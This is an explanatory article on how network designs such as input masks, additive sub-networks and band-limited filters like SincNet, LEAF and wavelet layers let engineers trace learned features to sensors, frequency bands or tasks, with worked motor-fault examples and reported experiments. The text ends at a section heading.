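# Architectural constraints that tie neural network features to sensors, frequencies or tasks

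## What it means to trace a learned feature to its origin

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a set of sensor readings, into an output, such as a prediction, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit uses numerical coefficients called weights to compute one number from the numbers it receives. A training procedure automatically adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Through training, the network learns features, which are quantities it computes from its input and uses in later computation. The simplest kind of feature is the output of a single unit.

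Because a network learns its features during training, the engineer who built it usually can't tell where a given feature comes from or what it is for. Attribution means tracing a feature or an output to the inputs or frequency bands it comes from, or to the tasks it serves. An engineer can do this by inspecting the trained network with a separate tool, or by building the network so that its wiring determines part of the attribution before training begins.

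Suppose a neural network uses vibration and temperature readings from an electric motor to detect faults in a bearing (the ring of steel balls or rollers in which the shaft turns) and to predict how long the motor will last. The output of one unit in the network rises before the fault alarm goes off. Tracing this unit means finding out which sensor and which vibration frequencies drive it, and which of the two tasks it contributes to. In an ordinary network, both sensors and all the vibration frequencies probably drive it to some degree, and it probably contributes to both tasks.

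### Why ordinary layers mix their inputs

In a dense layer every unit receives every input. For the motor, one unit computes

h = σ(w₁ · vibration + w₂ · temperature + b)

where w₁ and w₂ are weights, b is a constant and σ is a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Nothing holds either weight at zero, and training rarely leaves one exactly there. The next layer then combines quantities that already contain both readings.

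A convolutional layer limits the stretch of time each output depends on, but not the sensors. It slides a short list of weights, called a filter, along a signal. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the stretch of signal beneath them and adds up the products, so each output depends on a short window of time. When the network receives signals from two sensors side by side, a standard convolutional layer gives each sensor its own list of weights and sums the results, so each output still mixes the sensors.

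A vibration record is a sum of sine waves, and convolving it with a filter shifts each wave in time and multiplies its amplitude by a factor that depends only on its frequency. Plotted against frequency, these factors give the magnitude of the filter's frequency response. A filter with the weights ½ and ½ averages neighbouring samples, which keeps slow swings almost intact and removes a signal that flips sign at every sample. A filter with the weights ½ and −½ nearly removes slow swings and keeps the sign-flipping signal. Halfway up the frequency range, both filters let through about 71 percent of a wave's amplitude, so even these two overlap heavily in the frequencies they pass. A longer filter whose weights are all free can have several peaks at unrelated frequencies, in which case its feature can't be tied to a single frequency.

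Attention, the operation at the centre of most language models, mixes items using weights that depend on the input. The layer scores each item in a set, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the items. If the item for vibration gets a weight of 0.8 and the item for temperature gets 0.2, these weights can be attributed to individual sensors only if earlier layers have kept the sensors separate. Otherwise, the vibration item also contains temperature information, and its weight of 0.8 applies to both sensors.

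### Attribution to a sensor, a band or a task

A feature belongs to the vibration sensor alone if changing the temperature reading by any amount, on any motor, does not change the feature. It belongs to a frequency band, such as 2 to 4 kilohertz, if adding or removing vibration outside that band does not affect it. Both attributions trace the feature back to its inputs.

Tracing a feature to a task means checking which outputs it affects. A feature serves only fault detection if deleting it changes the alarm and never the predicted lifetime. In the usual design for several tasks, all the outputs draw on one shared set of features, so nothing guarantees that a feature serves only one task. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) reviews some studies that still found specialised sub-networks in ordinary networks trained on several tasks. Another study in the survey found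 that sub-networks do not tend to be reused for similar sub-tasks, so it seems unwise to rely on this specialisation.

The alternative in that survey is to build the network from modules. A routing function selects modules for each task or example, and an aggregation function combines their outputs. An engineer who fixes the routing by hand knows before training which modules serve fault detection. If the network learns the routing, the engineer has to inspect it after training to find out, and may find that every task uses every module.

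### Explanations after training and limits built into the design

A post-hoc explanation is computed after training, by a method that played no part in the network's design. Many such methods perturb the input and record how the output changes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that the explanation comes from the explanation method, not the model, and may fail to reflect how the model reached its result. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, add that attribution methods often measure only local sensitivity. (They work at Guide Labs, which builds the kind of model they recommend, so they have a stake in the contrast.) In the motor example, raising the temperature reading from 60 to 61 degrees may leave the alarm unchanged, while the same network may respond sharply to the same rise at 90.

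An architectural constraint is a limit on what a network can compute that is built into its structure and holds whatever the network learns. Afchar and Hennequin (2020), in *Making Neural Networks Interpretable with Attribution*, used one to study why listeners skip songs on a streaming service. They multiply the weights by a fixed mask of zeros and ones. With a zero in front of the temperature weight, the motor's unit becomes

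h = σ(1 · w₁ · vibration + 0 · w₂ · temperature + b)

and temperature drops out, whatever value training gives w₂. The same rule carries through a deep network, provided that each unit receives numbers only from units whose permitted inputs lie within its own permitted set. What results is a dependence guarantee, the assurance that a unit's output cannot change when inputs outside its permitted set change:

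h(vibration, temperature) = h(vibration, temperature′)

for every vibration reading and every pair of temperatures. No finite series of tests on a finished network could establish a statement about every input. Here the wiring alone proves it. On synthetic data and on recommendation tasks Afchar and Hennequin report predictive performance close to that of unmasked networks.

However, the guarantee only applies from the network's input onward. If an earlier processing step rescales the vibration signal according to temperature, the vibration input carries temperature information even though the mask is intact.

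Some designs that researchers call interpretable do not come with this assurance. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) defines a design as intrinsically interpretable if its interpretable parts lie on the path of computation, so that modifying them directly changes the output. The paper includes hybrids in which a side channel carries additional information around those parts. In such a hybrid, the vibration unit could lie on the path to the fault alarm while temperature information reached the alarm through the side channel.

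### Dependence, contribution and representation

Tracing a feature to its origin can mean finding what the feature can depend on, how much an input contributed to a particular output, or what the feature represents in the world. People tend to confuse these three questions, and even a perfect dependence guarantee settles only the first. A few invented numbers show how the answers can differ.

Suppose that a heavy load on the motor raises both readings, while a bearing fault raises only the vibration. (Real faults can also produce heat; leave that aside.) In convenient units,

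vibration = fault + load, temperature = load

and faults occur independently of load. Training produces a unit that computes vibration minus temperature. On a motor with a fault of severity 1 under a load of 3, the sensors read 4 and 3, and the unit outputs 1.

This unit can depend on both sensors, and if it represents anything, it represents the fault. The temperature reading alone carries no information about faults. Measured from readings of zero, vibration contributed 4 and temperature −3. Measured from a healthy motor under the same load, whose sensors would both read 3, vibration contributed 1 and temperature 0. Both pairs of contributions sum to the unit's output of 1. An input's contribution is therefore the share that a particular decomposition assigns to it, and the number means little until someone states which decomposition was used.

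Statisticians call an input like this temperature reading a suppressor variable. It has no association with the target but improves the prediction by cancelling a disturbance in another input. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses the same construction, with one input that contains signal plus disturbance and a second that contains only the disturbance, and shows that several popular attribution methods give the second input importance. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), the scores of some gradient-based techniques reduce to the model's weights when the model is linear. For the motor's unit, those weights are 1 and −1. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes an input's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the target, and argues that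 an input should be called important only if it has a statistical relation to the target.

That last step is doubtful. The unit needs the temperature reading to distinguish a loaded motor from a damaged one. The attribution methods seem to mislead only when a reader treats an input's contribution to the unit as evidence about the world, and concludes that heat is a symptom of bearing faults.

Masking the temperature sensor makes the unit output the vibration reading alone, which guarantees that the feature does not depend on the temperature reading. But the vibration reading is the sum of fault severity and load. If load has four times the variance of fault severity across the fleet, it accounts for 80 percent of the variance in this feature. An engineer who labels the feature "bearing fault, from the vibration sensor" has named the right sensor, but the feature mostly reflects load. The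 feature also predicts the temperature reading, even though it cannot depend on it.

A common way to test whether this unit represents load is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal values. A probe would recover a good estimate of load from this unit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such a result shows only that the property can be decoded at that point, not that the model represents it there. Showing that the model uses the feature requires changing the feature and observing the output. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about features on six levels, from a property that some decoder can partly recover to an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. A mask on the inputs does not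 by itself establish any of these levels.

### The dispute over what counts as a feature

Researchers don't agree on what a feature is in the first place. One influential view starts from the activations of a layer, the list of its units' outputs for a given input, and treats that list as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. On the linear representation hypothesis, a feature is a fixed direction in this space. In the form that Shi and colleagues give, the activations are approximately a sum,

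h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + …

where each w is a direction and each ρ(x) is the degree to which the input has a certain property. The attraction is practical. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, researchers can measure such a feature by projecting the activations onto its direction, and can try to influence behaviour by adding or subtracting the direction.

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* that a direction in a network's activations can exist without affecting its output. They define a feature as a characteristic of the input that has a common internal representation and that the network uses to form its output. A later layer may map two clearly separated groups of activations to the same result, in which case the separation has no effect. To test this, they coloured clothing images with ten colours and trained convolutional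 networks to name the garment, varying how closely colour went with garment type. A probe could read the colour from the activations even when the colouring was random and useless for the task. When they replaced the activations with centroids, vectors that summarise how a part of the network acts on inputs near a given one, the colour was readable only to the extent that it mattered for the task. This is good evidence against counting every readable direction as a feature, but weaker evidence that features are found in centroids, because the test covered only one planted property in small networks.

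Some of the disagreement is about what "feature" means. The word sometimes refers to something inside the network and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve in an image. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls the first the *vehicle* and the second the *content*, terms borrowed from philosophy. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a vehicle, specifically a subspace of the network's internal representation, and leave its meaning to be settled by further evidence. Defining a feature as a quantity that the network computes and later uses also identifies a vehicle. This definition adds Walker and colleagues' requirement that the network use the feature, and it leaves the content open. It suits constrained architectures because the design determines where to look, such as the output of a particular filter or sub-network.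 What is found there isn't necessarily simple, since a unit that receives only vibration can still respond to load, a worn bearing and a loose mounting bolt.

### Four constraints

Several families of networks have built-in limits of this kind. SincNet, designed for raw audio, restricts its first-layer filters to frequency bands, and neural additive models give each input its own sub-network. B-cos networks bound the output of each unit, and models with shared variable embeddings use one set of learned vectors for all tasks.

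| Constraint | What the design restricts | What an engineer can trace | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters restricted to a frequency band | The shape of each filter's frequency response | A filter's output to a range of frequencies | Which bands training selects, and what later layers do with them |
| Separate sub-networks | The inputs that reach each sub-network | A feature to a sensor or group of inputs | The function each sub-network learns |
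| Units with bounded outputs | How large a unit's output can be for an input of a given size | One output to contributions from the individual inputs | Which inputs a unit depends on |
| Component pools shared across tasks | The parts from which a task can draw | The weight each task gives to each part | What each part does, and whether tasks divide the parts among themselves |

Only separate sub-networks strictly guarantee which sensors a feature can depend on. A band-limited filter comes close to guaranteeing which frequencies a feature can depend on, but no filter of finite length completely blocks a whole range of frequencies.

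The simplest way to join separate sub-networks is an additive model, whose prediction is a constant plus one function of each input. For the motor's remaining life that means

life = f₀ + f₁(vibration) + f₂(temperature)

and the contribution of each sensor is simply the value of its function. The price is that the model cannot express a combined effect, such as heat that shortens life only in a motor that also shakes. Gao and colleagues describe extensions that add functions of pairs of inputs, at a higher computational and statistical cost.

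Additive models also raise the question of identifiability, which is whether the data and the model's structure determine a quantity uniquely. Suppose the two readings, suitably rescaled, are equal in every maintenance record. Then life = 10 − 2 · vibration, life = 10 − 2 · temperature and life = 10 − vibration − temperature fit the records equally well. All three keep the sub-networks completely separate, yet the first attributes the whole reduction in life to vibration, the second attributes it to temperature, and the third divides it equally between them. More records of the same kind would not distinguish these models. That would take a motor that runs hot without shaking, or shakes without running hot.

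## Filters restricted to a frequency band

A network can limit a convolutional filter to a single frequency band by computing the filter's weights from a formula that always produces one band, and training only the few numbers in that formula. *Interpretable Convolutional Filters with SincNet* (Ravanelli and Bengio, 2018) applies this method to raw audio. Each filter in the first layer of the network, SincNet, has two trained numbers, the lower and upper cut-off frequencies of its passband (the range of frequencies it lets through). The later layers are ordinary.

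### From two cut-offs to a full set of weights

An ideal low-pass filter passes every frequency below its cut-off unchanged and blocks every frequency above it. Subtracting a low-pass filter with cut-off f₁ from one with a higher cut-off f₂ leaves only the band from f₁ to f₂, because everything below f₁ cancels.

To apply this filter to a recording, the network needs it as a list of weights, and the inverse Fourier transform turns a frequency response into such a list. For an ideal low-pass filter with cut-off f, it gives 2f sinc(2πfn), where n counts samples from the centre of the filter and sinc(x) = sin(x)/x. The band-pass filter is therefore

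g[n] = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n)

with both cut-offs expressed as fractions of the sampling rate.

If the motor's vibration sensor takes 16,000 samples a second and the filter should pass 2 to 4 kilohertz, then f₁ = 0.125 and f₂ = 0.25. The weight at the centre is 2 × (0.25 − 0.125) = 0.25, and the next four on either side are 0.093, −0.159, −0.181 and 0. A filter with unconstrained weights could take the same values, but further training could change it into something other than a single-band filter. Here, moving a cut-off changes nearly all the weights together and always gives another single band.

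The formula produces weights without end in both directions, so the network has to stop at some length L. An abrupt stop causes ripples in the passband and lets some of the blocked frequencies leak through. Ravanelli and Bengio reduce both effects by multiplying the weights by a Hamming window, which tapers the ends:

w[n] = 0.54 − 0.46 cos(2πn/L)

where n now counts from the filter's first weight. The factor is 0.08 at the ends and 1 in the middle. They also tried three other standard windows and saw no significant difference in performance.

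Training could push the lower cut-off below zero or above the upper one. To prevent this, SincNet does not use the trained values directly but computes

f₁′ = |f₁| and f₂′ = f₁ + |f₂ − f₁|

If training moves the cut-offs to 0.25 and 0.20, the filter uses 0.25 and 0.30. As printed, the second expression keeps the order only while f₁ is positive: from −0.10 and 0.05 the cut-offs come out as 0.10 and 0.05. A recent descendant avoids the problem. Chowdhury, Samui and Saha (2026), in *SincDPNet*, recognise bathroom sounds with a network that learns a lower cut-off and a bandwidth:

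f₁ = f_min + |a| and f₂ = min(f₁ + f_min + |b|, half the sampling rate)

where a and b are the trained numbers and f_min is a small constant. The upper limit is there because a sampled signal can't carry frequencies above half its sampling rate. Ravanelli and Bengio set no such limit, having observed that the cut-offs stayed below it anyway.

Training adjusts each number according to its gradient, the rate at which the network's error E changes with that number. Because 2f sinc(2πfn) equals sin(2πfn)/(πn), the weight at position n changes with the upper cut-off at the rate 2cos(2πf₂n). The chain rule then gives

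∂E/∂f₂ = Σₙ (∂E/∂h[n]) · w[n] · 2cos(2πf₂n)

where h[n] = g[n]w[n] is the finished filter. The lower cut-off has the same expression with f₁ and a minus sign. The factor ∂E/∂h[n] is the gradient that a free weight in the same position would receive. Multiplying these gradients by a cosine and adding them up measures how strongly they contain the cosine's frequency, so a cut-off moves only in response to what the error gains or loses near that edge of the band. A useful frequency far away from the band has almost no effect on it.

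A layer of 80 free filters with 100 weights each has 8,000 parameters to train, while a SincNet layer of the same size has 160. Doubling the filter length raises the first count to 16,000 but doesn't change the second. Longer filters are useful because they have sharper cutoffs at the edges of their frequency bands. Ravanelli and Bengio used 251 weights per filter in their experiments, and a free layer with filters of that length would have 20,080 weights to train.

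### SincNet's original experiments

The main test was speaker identification, in which the network predicts which of its training speakers produced a recorded sentence. Ravanelli and Bengio used two collections of English speech, TIMIT with 462 speakers and LibriSpeech with 2,484, and trained on only 12 to 15 seconds of speech per person. SincNet processed each recording in 200-millisecond pieces and averaged its predictions over them.

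One comparison model was the same network with free filters in its first layer. Another received features from a fixed filter bank, a set of filters that run in parallel on the same signal. The standard bank for speech spaces its bands on the mel scale, which follows human pitch perception and puts more filters at low frequencies. The percentages of misidentified sentences were as follows.

| First stage | TIMIT | LibriSpeech |
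|---|---|---|
| SincNet | 0.85% | 0.96% |
| Free filters | 1.65% | 1.00% |
| Fixed filter bank | 0.86% | 1.55% |

SincNet matched the fixed bank on the small collection, TIMIT, and did slightly better than the free filters on the large one. Neither competitor did well on both. The error counts on TIMIT were small, though. Of 1,386 test sentences, three per speaker, SincNet and the fixed bank each got about 12 wrong and the free filters about 23.

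The evidence from speech recognition is firmer because the same researchers trained each model five times from different random starting points. *Speech and Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet* (Ravanelli and Bengio, 2018) reports that SincNet got 17.2 percent of the speech sounds in TIMIT wrong, compared with 18.1 percent for free filters and 18.3 percent for the fixed bank. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.2 points. On sentences recorded in a home, with noise and echo, SincNet got 37.2 percent of the words wrong, and the other two got about 40 percent wrong.

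Ravanelli and Bengio added up the frequency responses of all the trained filters to see which frequencies they covered. For speaker identification, the sum had three peaks. The first was near the pitch of the voice, which averages 133 hertz for men and 234 for women. The second was near 500 hertz, the average first formant of English vowels. (Formants are resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish one vowel from another and vary between speakers.) The third ran from 900 to 1,400 hertz, where some vowels have their second formant. The free filters also emphasised low frequencies but showed no clear formant peaks.

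Ravanelli and Bengio conclude that the filter bank adapted to the task. They plausibly match its peaks to pitch and formants, but they made the comparison after training and with average values. Pitch and the lower formants cover so much of the range below 1,400 hertz that a peak almost anywhere in it would have been near one of them.

One test of SincNet used TIMIT recordings with strong noise added between 2.0 and 2.5 kilohertz. SincNet and a network with free filters were both trained to recognise speech from these recordings. A filter bank that adapts to its data should respond less in the noisy band, and by the end of training both did. In SincNet the gap was already visible after one hour of speech, when the free filters had only begun to favour low frequencies. Training can therefore move SincNet's cut-offs away from a useless band, and the constraint's advantage over free filters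 in this test is speed.

Fainberg, Klejch and colleagues (2019), in *Acoustic Model Adaptation from Raw Waveforms with SincNet*, isolated the effect of the bands more cleanly. They trained a speech recogniser with 40 sinc filters on recordings of adults in meetings and tested it on British children reading aloud, where its word error rate was 68.19 percent. Retraining only the filters' 80 cut-offs, in a single pass over other recordings of children, reduced the error rate to 31.65 percent. A network trained on children's speech from the start reached 20.46 percent, so adjusting 80 of the roughly nine million parameters closed about three quarters of the gap.

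The upper part of the filter bank shifted to higher frequencies, consistent with children's shorter vocal tracts, which have higher resonances. After the shift, the filters that had passed adult resonances to the later layers passed the children's instead. Fainberg and colleagues also adapted the network to individual children. Retraining the cut-offs reduced the error from 59.06 to 20.34 percent, while retraining only the volume of each filter reduced it to 32.37 percent. The position of the bands clearly matters for this network, although the volumes may have been at a disadvantage because they were constant during the original training.

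### From free filters to frozen ones

Other designs leave more to training than SincNet does, or less. Near the free end is the first layer that Yuan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *FE-MCFormer*, built for diagnosing machine faults. It splits the signal into its frequency components with a Fourier transform F, multiplies each component by a trained weight of its own, transforms the result back and adds it to the original:

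output = x + γ F⁻¹(W ⊙ F(x))

Here W is the list of weights, ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication, and γ is a scaling factor between 0 and 1. An engineer can read the weight for each frequency. But the design doesn't exclude any frequency, because the added copy of x contains them all. A component disappears only if training sets its weight to exactly −1/γ.

LEAF, short for "learnable audio frontend", is closer to SincNet. In place of the sinc filter, Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues (2021), in *LEAF*, use a Gabor filter, which is a wave inside a bell-shaped envelope:

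φ(t) = e^(i2πηt) · 1/(√(2π) σ) · e^(−t²/(2σ²))

Training sets the centre frequency η and the length of the envelope σ. A longer envelope gives a narrower band. The frequency response is itself a bell curve centred on η, so the filter has no ripples and does not need a Hamming window. However, the band has no sharp cut-off, because the curve fades out gradually on both sides. The first factor is a complex number, equivalent to two waves a quarter of a cycle apart. The layer squares the magnitude of the filtered signal to get the energy in the band at each moment. A bank of 40 such filters, each 401 weights long, has 80 trained numbers, whereas free filters would have 16,040.

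Zeghidour and colleagues compared four options for a network's first stage on eight audio tasks, from birdsong detection to language identification. LEAF averaged 76.9 percent correct, the fixed mel filter bank 73.9, SincNet 73.1 and a bank of unconstrained filters 72.9. SincNet did best only at identifying speakers, the task Ravanelli and Bengio designed it for.

LEAF's lead is little evidence that learning the bands helps, however, because LEAF also learns how strongly to compress the loudness in each band, whereas the mel bank in this comparison used a fixed logarithm. When Zeghidour and colleagues gave the learned filters and the mel bank the same learned compression from earlier work, both averaged 76.4 percent. When both used LEAF's version of that compression, the learned filters were ahead by 0.9 points, about the margin of error.

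Wavelet layers tie the filter's shape down further. In the machine-fault network of Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *WaveletKernelNet*, every filter is a stretched and shifted copy of one waveform ψ:

ψ_(u,s)(t) = (1/√s) · ψ((t − u)/s)

The trained numbers are the scale s and the shift u. One of the waveforms they tried is the Morlet wavelet, ψ(t) = C e^(−t²/2) cos(5t), where C is a constant. Stretched and shifted, it becomes

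ψ_(u,s)(t) = (C/√s) · e^(−(t−u)²/(2s²)) · cos(5(t − u)/s)

Like the Gabor filter, the Morlet filter is a wave in a bell-shaped envelope, but s controls both the wave and the envelope. Stretching the waveform lowers its frequency and narrows its band in the same proportion, so the band's width at half height is always about 47 percent of its centre frequency. A Morlet filter centred on 3 kilohertz is about 1.4 kilohertz wide, and no setting of s and u can match the motor's band of 2 to 4 kilohertz. SincNet and the wavelet layer both train two numbers per filter, but in the wavelet layer only s affects the frequency band, while u shifts the filter in time.

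On vibration recordings from bearings in seven conditions, the network diagnosed 92.85 percent correctly with the Morlet layer, 89.59 percent with unconstrained filters and 99.91 percent with a layer of Laplace wavelets. The Laplace wavelet starts abruptly and dies away, like the ringing of a machine part after a knock, and Li and colleagues attribute its accuracy to its resemblance to the impacts of a damaged bearing. If they are right, the shape of the waveform in time mattered more here than the choice of band.

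These accuracies are probably inflated for every model in the test. Li and colleagues cut each recording into short windows and divided the windows at random between training and testing, so the test used only bearings that were also in the training data.

At the fixed end, training does not touch the filters at all. Zanola, Tshimanga and colleagues (2025), in *xEEGNet*, classify electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. Their network sorts people into those with Alzheimer's disease, those with frontotemporal dementia and those with neither. The first layer computes

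y_b = x ∗ k_b

for seven constant filters k_b, where ∗ stands for convolution. The filters cover conventional EEG bands, such as theta (4 to 8 hertz) and alpha (8 to 12 hertz). The required length comes from a rule of thumb,

L ≈ (A / 22 decibels) × (sampling rate / Δf)

where A is the desired attenuation outside the band and Δf is the width of the slope at its edge. At 125 samples a second, reducing the amplitude tenfold (20 decibels) within 1 hertz takes about 114 weights, and Zanola and colleagues used 125.

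xEEGNet has 168 trained parameters, about a 200th as many as ShallowNet, the free-filter network it is based on. Training had hardly moved ShallowNet's filters from their random starting values, so freezing them risked little. ShallowNet's median accuracy was 1.5 percent higher than xEEGNet's and its mean 0.3 percent lower. Neither difference means much, because xEEGNet's accuracy ranged from 34.4 to 74.5 percent depending on which of the 88 people were in the test group, and guessing would give about 33 percent.

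A bank of frozen filters can't adapt its band edges to the data. People with Alzheimer's disease tend to have more theta and less alpha activity. If a patient's rhythm slows from 9 to 7.5 hertz, the frozen filters show a loss in one band and a gain in another, although only one rhythm has changed frequency. A filter with trained cut-offs could widen to cover both frequencies.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether learning the cut-offs helps by training the same network with different first layers. They measured performance by macro-F1, an average over the classes that penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Filters with trained cut-offs scored 0.651, frozen sinc filters 0.644 and free filters 0.615. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.05, so these differences are too small to rank the three. For these sounds, at least, the reason to restrict the filters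 is that an engineer can read their bands in hertz, with no visible loss of accuracy.

### Tracing a class to its bands

Knowing each filter's band, an engineer can ask which bands go with which class. SincDPNet distinguishes seven classes of sound, including a flushing toilet, a shower, two kinds of tap, a door, and a walker or crutch. Chowdhury and colleagues computed the mean activation energy for each class and filter. With energy defined in the usual way, as the average squared output, this is

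E(c, i) = average over recordings x of class c of [average over time of (x ∗ gᵢ)²]

where gᵢ is filter i. The result is a table with a row for each class and a column for each filter. Because every column has a known band, each row is a coarse spectrum of its class.

The flush, the shower and the bathroom tap excited nearly the same filters. The door, the walker and the basin tap each excited a more distinct group. Chowdhury and colleagues use this pattern to explain the network's mistakes. It fits some of them, since the compact network with 25 filters often mistook a flush for the bathroom tap.

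The basin tap has distinct bands, but the compact network recognised only 8.2 percent of its recordings and assigned most of the others to the bathroom tap or the shower. A larger network, with 59 filters and a wider body, recognised 85.2 percent. The compact network also mistook the door for the walker in 67.7 percent of cases, but the walker for the door in only 1.0 percent. Two spectra overlap equally in both directions, so overlap can't explain this difference. Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that timing is the cause, because a walker makes a series of knocks and a single knock from the series sounds like a door.

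Activation energy describes the filtered recordings before the rest of the network processes them. A class can have high energy in a band that the classifier ignores. Silencing the filter would show whether the class's score depends on that band.

xEEGNet permits a much tighter trace, because almost nothing happens between its filters and its decision. Each band's signals pass through one set of weights over the electrodes, and the network then computes the mean power P_b of the result. The score of class c is

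score(c) = Σ_b w(c, b) · 10 log₁₀ P_b

which is a weighted sum of seven band powers in decibels. With three classes there are 21 weights, and they are the whole of the classifier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Alzheimer's class has a weight of 0.1 for theta and −0.1 for alpha. A recording with 3 decibels more theta and 2 decibels less alpha than the average recording then scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 higher for Alzheimer's. The split between the two bands is exact, but as with the motor's two sensors, the shares depend on the chosen reference, here the average recording.

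### What the constraint guarantees

The trained numbers completely determine a filter's frequency response H(f). So if two recordings x and x′ differ only at frequencies outside the band, the filter's outputs y and y′, before any further processing, satisfy

‖y − y′‖ ≤ ε ‖x − x′‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the summed squares and ε is the largest value of |H(f)| among the frequencies at which the recordings differ. A strict dependence guarantee would require ε = 0, so a finite filter can only approach one.

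A longer filter comes closer to passing only its band. For a Hamming window with L weights, the textbook figures are a slope about 3.3 × (sampling rate / L) wide, centred on the cut-off, and an ε below 1/400 beyond the slope. With 251 weights at 16,000 samples a second, the slope is about 210 hertz wide. The motor's filter for 2 to 4 kilohertz would therefore reduce any vibration below about 1.9 or above about 4.1 kilohertz at least 400-fold. Changing the window cannot make up for a filter that is too short, because distinguishing two frequencies takes a stretch of signal roughly as long as one divided by their difference.

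| Network | Trained numbers per filter | Weights per filter | Samples per second | Finest distinction in frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAF | Centre frequency and envelope length | 401 | 16,000 | 40 Hz |
| SincNet | Two cut-offs | 251 | 16,000 | 64 Hz |
| SincDPNet | Lower cut-off and bandwidth | 401 | 20,000 | 50 Hz |
| WaveletKernelNet | Scale and time shift | 16 | 96,000 | 6,000 Hz |
| xEEGNet | None | 125 | 125 | 1 Hz |

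When a filter's two trained cut-offs are closer together than the value in the last column, the filter passes a wider band than the cut-offs indicate. A wavelet filter in Li and colleagues' network spans a sixth of a millisecond, so it can do little more than separate low vibrations from very high ones.

Normalisation can undo the guarantee that a filter's output depends only on its own band, even when the filters are long. SincNet rescales each piece of audio to a standard overall strength before filtering it. If a 50 hertz hum quadruples the variance of a piece, the rescaling halves the amplitude of everything else in it, so the output of a filter for 2 to 4 kilohertz drops by half although nothing in its band has changed. SincDPNet also rescales its input, by the largest value in each recording, and xEEGNet does so by each electrode's standard deviation. In all three networks, a filter's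 output therefore depends on the content of its band relative to the strength of the whole signal.

SincNet normalises again after the filters, across all of them, so each filter's output also depends on the others. LEAF avoids this dependence by normalising each band only by its own recent energy.

Squaring a single filter's output, or averaging it over time, gives a feature that still depends only on that filter's frequency band. This is no longer true once a layer combines the outputs of different filters. In SincNet, this happens in the second layer, where each of the 60 filters receives all 80 outputs of the first layer. In xEEGNet, the bands stay separate until the final weighted sum.

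## What a learned frequency band does and does not show

Researchers often take a trained filter's band as a sign of which frequencies matter for the task. If training left one of the motor's filters with cut-offs at 2 and 4 kilohertz, for example, an engineer might conclude that training settled on this band because bearing faults show up there. *SincQDR-VAD* (2025) presents a speech detector with 64 sinc filters and interprets their cut-offs as marking the frequency regions most relevant to detecting speech. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) describes a network that recognises individual ships by their sound, and calls the trained filters "an empirical readout of what the task demanded".

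A conclusion drawn from a filter's cut-off frequencies holds only if the filter passes the band they specify, training set that band, and the network's results depend on it. Any of these conditions can fail even when the cut-offs look sensible.

### Stated and realised bands

The edges of a SincNet filter are about 210 hertz wide, which hardly matters for a band 2,000 hertz across. It matters a great deal for a narrow one. Take a filter with cut-offs at 120 and 150 hertz, around the average pitch of a man's voice. Its 251 weights cover 16 milliseconds, or about two cycles of a wave in that band. The Hamming window spreads every single frequency into a hump that is about

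1.8 × 16,000 / 251 ≈ 115 hertz

wide at half its height. The filter therefore passes everything from roughly 77 to 193 hertz at half its peak amplitude or more, a band almost four times as wide as the cut-offs state.

This may not show in the network's accuracy. When Chowdhury and colleagues shortened the filters of their bathroom-sound network from 401 weights to 101, the edges widened from about 165 to 650 hertz, but the macro-F1 score fell only from 0.657 to 0.638, well within the variation between runs.

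A programming error can move the bands altogether. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, describe one in a network of their own. Its first layer has 64 sinc filters with 501 weights each, and the design called for them to cover 2 to 100 hertz in recordings with 200 samples a second. The sinc formula needs the product of frequency and time. An engineer can give the frequency as a fraction of the sampling rate and count time in samples, or give the frequency in hertz and the time in seconds. The code divided both by the sampling rate:

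2π · (f / 200) · (n / 200)

As a result, a filter meant for f hertz is actually tuned to f/200 hertz. One meant for 10 hertz is tuned to 0.05 hertz, where a single cycle takes 20 seconds. The filter spans only 2.5 seconds, so it can't distinguish such a wave from a constant. All 64 filters acted as low-pass filters, with half-power cutoffs between 0.24 and 0.73 hertz.

Jeon and colleagues confirmed this by passing pure sine waves through the filters. The filter with stated cut-offs of 10 and 13 hertz multiplied the amplitude of a 0.3 hertz wave by 169 and that of a 10 hertz wave by 0.07. With the error corrected, the factors were 0.01 and 27.6.

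In one task, the network had to tell which of two movements a person was imagining. Imagined movement changes the strength of brain rhythms between 8 and 30 hertz. The filters reduced the share of the signal's power at those frequencies from 14 percent to 0.58 percent and raised the share below 1 hertz from 37 to 91 percent.

The sinc layer nevertheless raised the score from 0.538, with an ordinary convolution in the first layer, to 0.715. Jeon and colleagues judged each change to their design by this score, the AUROC of a probe trained on the network's internal values. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. A simple classifier that reads only the signal's power in five frequency bands scored 0.691. These numbers come from a project log because the original outputs no longer exist. The network was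 working mostly with slow changes in voltage, which seem to carry information about imagined movement too, but anyone who had seen the stated cut-offs next to the improvement would probably have concluded that the network had found the movement rhythms.

### Filters that stay near their starting values

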